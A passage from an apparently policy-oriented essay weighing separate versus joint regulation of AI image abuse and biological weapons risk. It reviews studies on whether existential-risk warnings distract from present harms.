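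Before seeing any results, a regulator should assume a 30 per cent chance that a randomly chosen developer will overlook the biological danger. That chance rises to 42 per cent if the developer fails on images and falls to 18 per cent if it does well, which is still much too high to skip the biology test.

These numbers are invented, and the connection could be weaker. A large company may have an excellent biology team and a poor image team. A company may allow sexual content as a business decision, as xAI did with its video generator, so an abusive image doesn't necessarily mean its engineers tried to prevent it and failed. The company's response is probably better evidence than the original failure. A company that ignores public complaints for a week may also ignore a worrying test result that nobody outside the company can see. This would justify checking the company's other tests more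 closely, but not assuming they are wrong.

### The case for separate policies

The case for separation rests on practical differences between the two harms.

| Premise | Best objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The triggers differ: dangerous capability for weapons, and sexual output for images. | One statute can contain both triggers, as the EU's does. | The statute is then shared, but its rules for the two harms are still separate. |
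| Different parties can prevent the harm: mostly apps and platforms for images, and developers and DNA sellers for biology. | Developers affect images too, as Stability AI's filtered model showed. | That helps with new models. Only downstream parties can do much about old ones. |
| The burden of proof differs: regulators can point to victims of image abuse, but must ask for proof of biological safety before any attack. | The abuse of a new video generator is also predictable before it has victims. | It is predictable because of what people did with older generators. Biology has no such record. |
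| The testing methods differ, because making CSAM to test a model is often a crime. | Governments can authorise testers. | Few have done so, and the training material would remain restricted. |
| A joint standard will be too strict for one harm or too weak for the other. | Legislators can write a general standard and apply it differently to each harm. | The separate tests then decide the outcome, and the general wording adds little. |

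Kale and colleagues, who made the argument about testing methods, also say that many solutions to the CSAM problem could help with less restricted harms. Separate research could therefore still produce shared tools.

Some people conclude from the premise about responsible parties that a developer's safeguards are pointless, because other companies have already released models without them. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, partly because the first popular tools influence what other people build later. Their reply works well for casual abuse but much less well for a determined biological attacker.

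The strongest part of the case for separation is its premise about a joint standard. Suppose a law allows safeguards to fail for at most 1 per cent of the people who seriously try to misuse a model. At that limit, if 100,000 people try to make abusive images, 1,000 will succeed, and if 50 people try to get help with a pathogen, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent reduces that chance to about 0.5 per cent, but no open image model could meet it, because a much larger share of offenders can retrain a model or download a version someone else has retrained.

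A joint standard must also specify whether removable safeguards count. In Commey's main example, default safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse but don't stop sophisticated attackers. If that is roughly right, a law should require such safeguards in image models even though people can remove them. But the same safeguards should count for very little when a developer asks to publish a model that could help someone make a weapon.

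### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present victims?

A shared review would also have to divide its time and money between the two kinds of harm. Many critics think that catastrophic risks already get too much of both. *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with these critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said fears for human existence must not distract from nearer dangers, including child sexual exploitation material, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

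Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies direct public debate towards the future, and makes politicians concentrate on future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from harms AI is causing now.

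Swoboda and colleagues find both premises poorly supported. They attribute the rise in investment more to ChatGPT than to existential warnings, and think that more investment could also pay for work on current harms. They add that many academics and civil society figures have signed warnings about existential risk alongside the executives. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the objections are sound. They show that critics have not proved that existential warnings distract from current harms, though the warnings may still do so.

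Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different risks.

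The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, the expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the next experiment, which had more participants.

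This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about current victims. But people can rate every risk highly, while an agency has to divide a limited budget among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

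Institutions' behavior gives mixed support to the distraction argument. The largest developers have detailed release thresholds for biology and none for intimate images, which fits the argument. But the EU added its ban on nudify tools within months of the Grok scandal, when its duties on systemic risk were already in force. OpenAI said it kept its framework narrow because severe risks need dedicated attention, so companies may neglect images more because of how they assign work than because of public debate. Kale and colleagues argue for funding several areas of safety at once, partly because work on child protection could bring quick results.

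People who worry about catastrophe also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They found that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, drew more concern.

Supporters of open models may therefore suspect that campaigners will use present victims to win broad restrictions they want for other reasons. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* warns against policies that reduce the benefits of open models without reducing their harms. Kamachee and colleagues document abuse from open video models in detail, but do not use it this way. They say that developers and hosting sites could greatly reduce the abuse without a ban on powerful open weights.

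A legislator can check for this problem by asking whether a proposed restriction would reduce the harm its supporters cite. A ban on publishing frontier language models, for example, would not stop anyone from making CSAM with Stable Diffusion. Figures on CSAM therefore don't support such a ban, but they are a good argument for making image developers filter their training data and for paying hosting sites' moderators to find abusive models.
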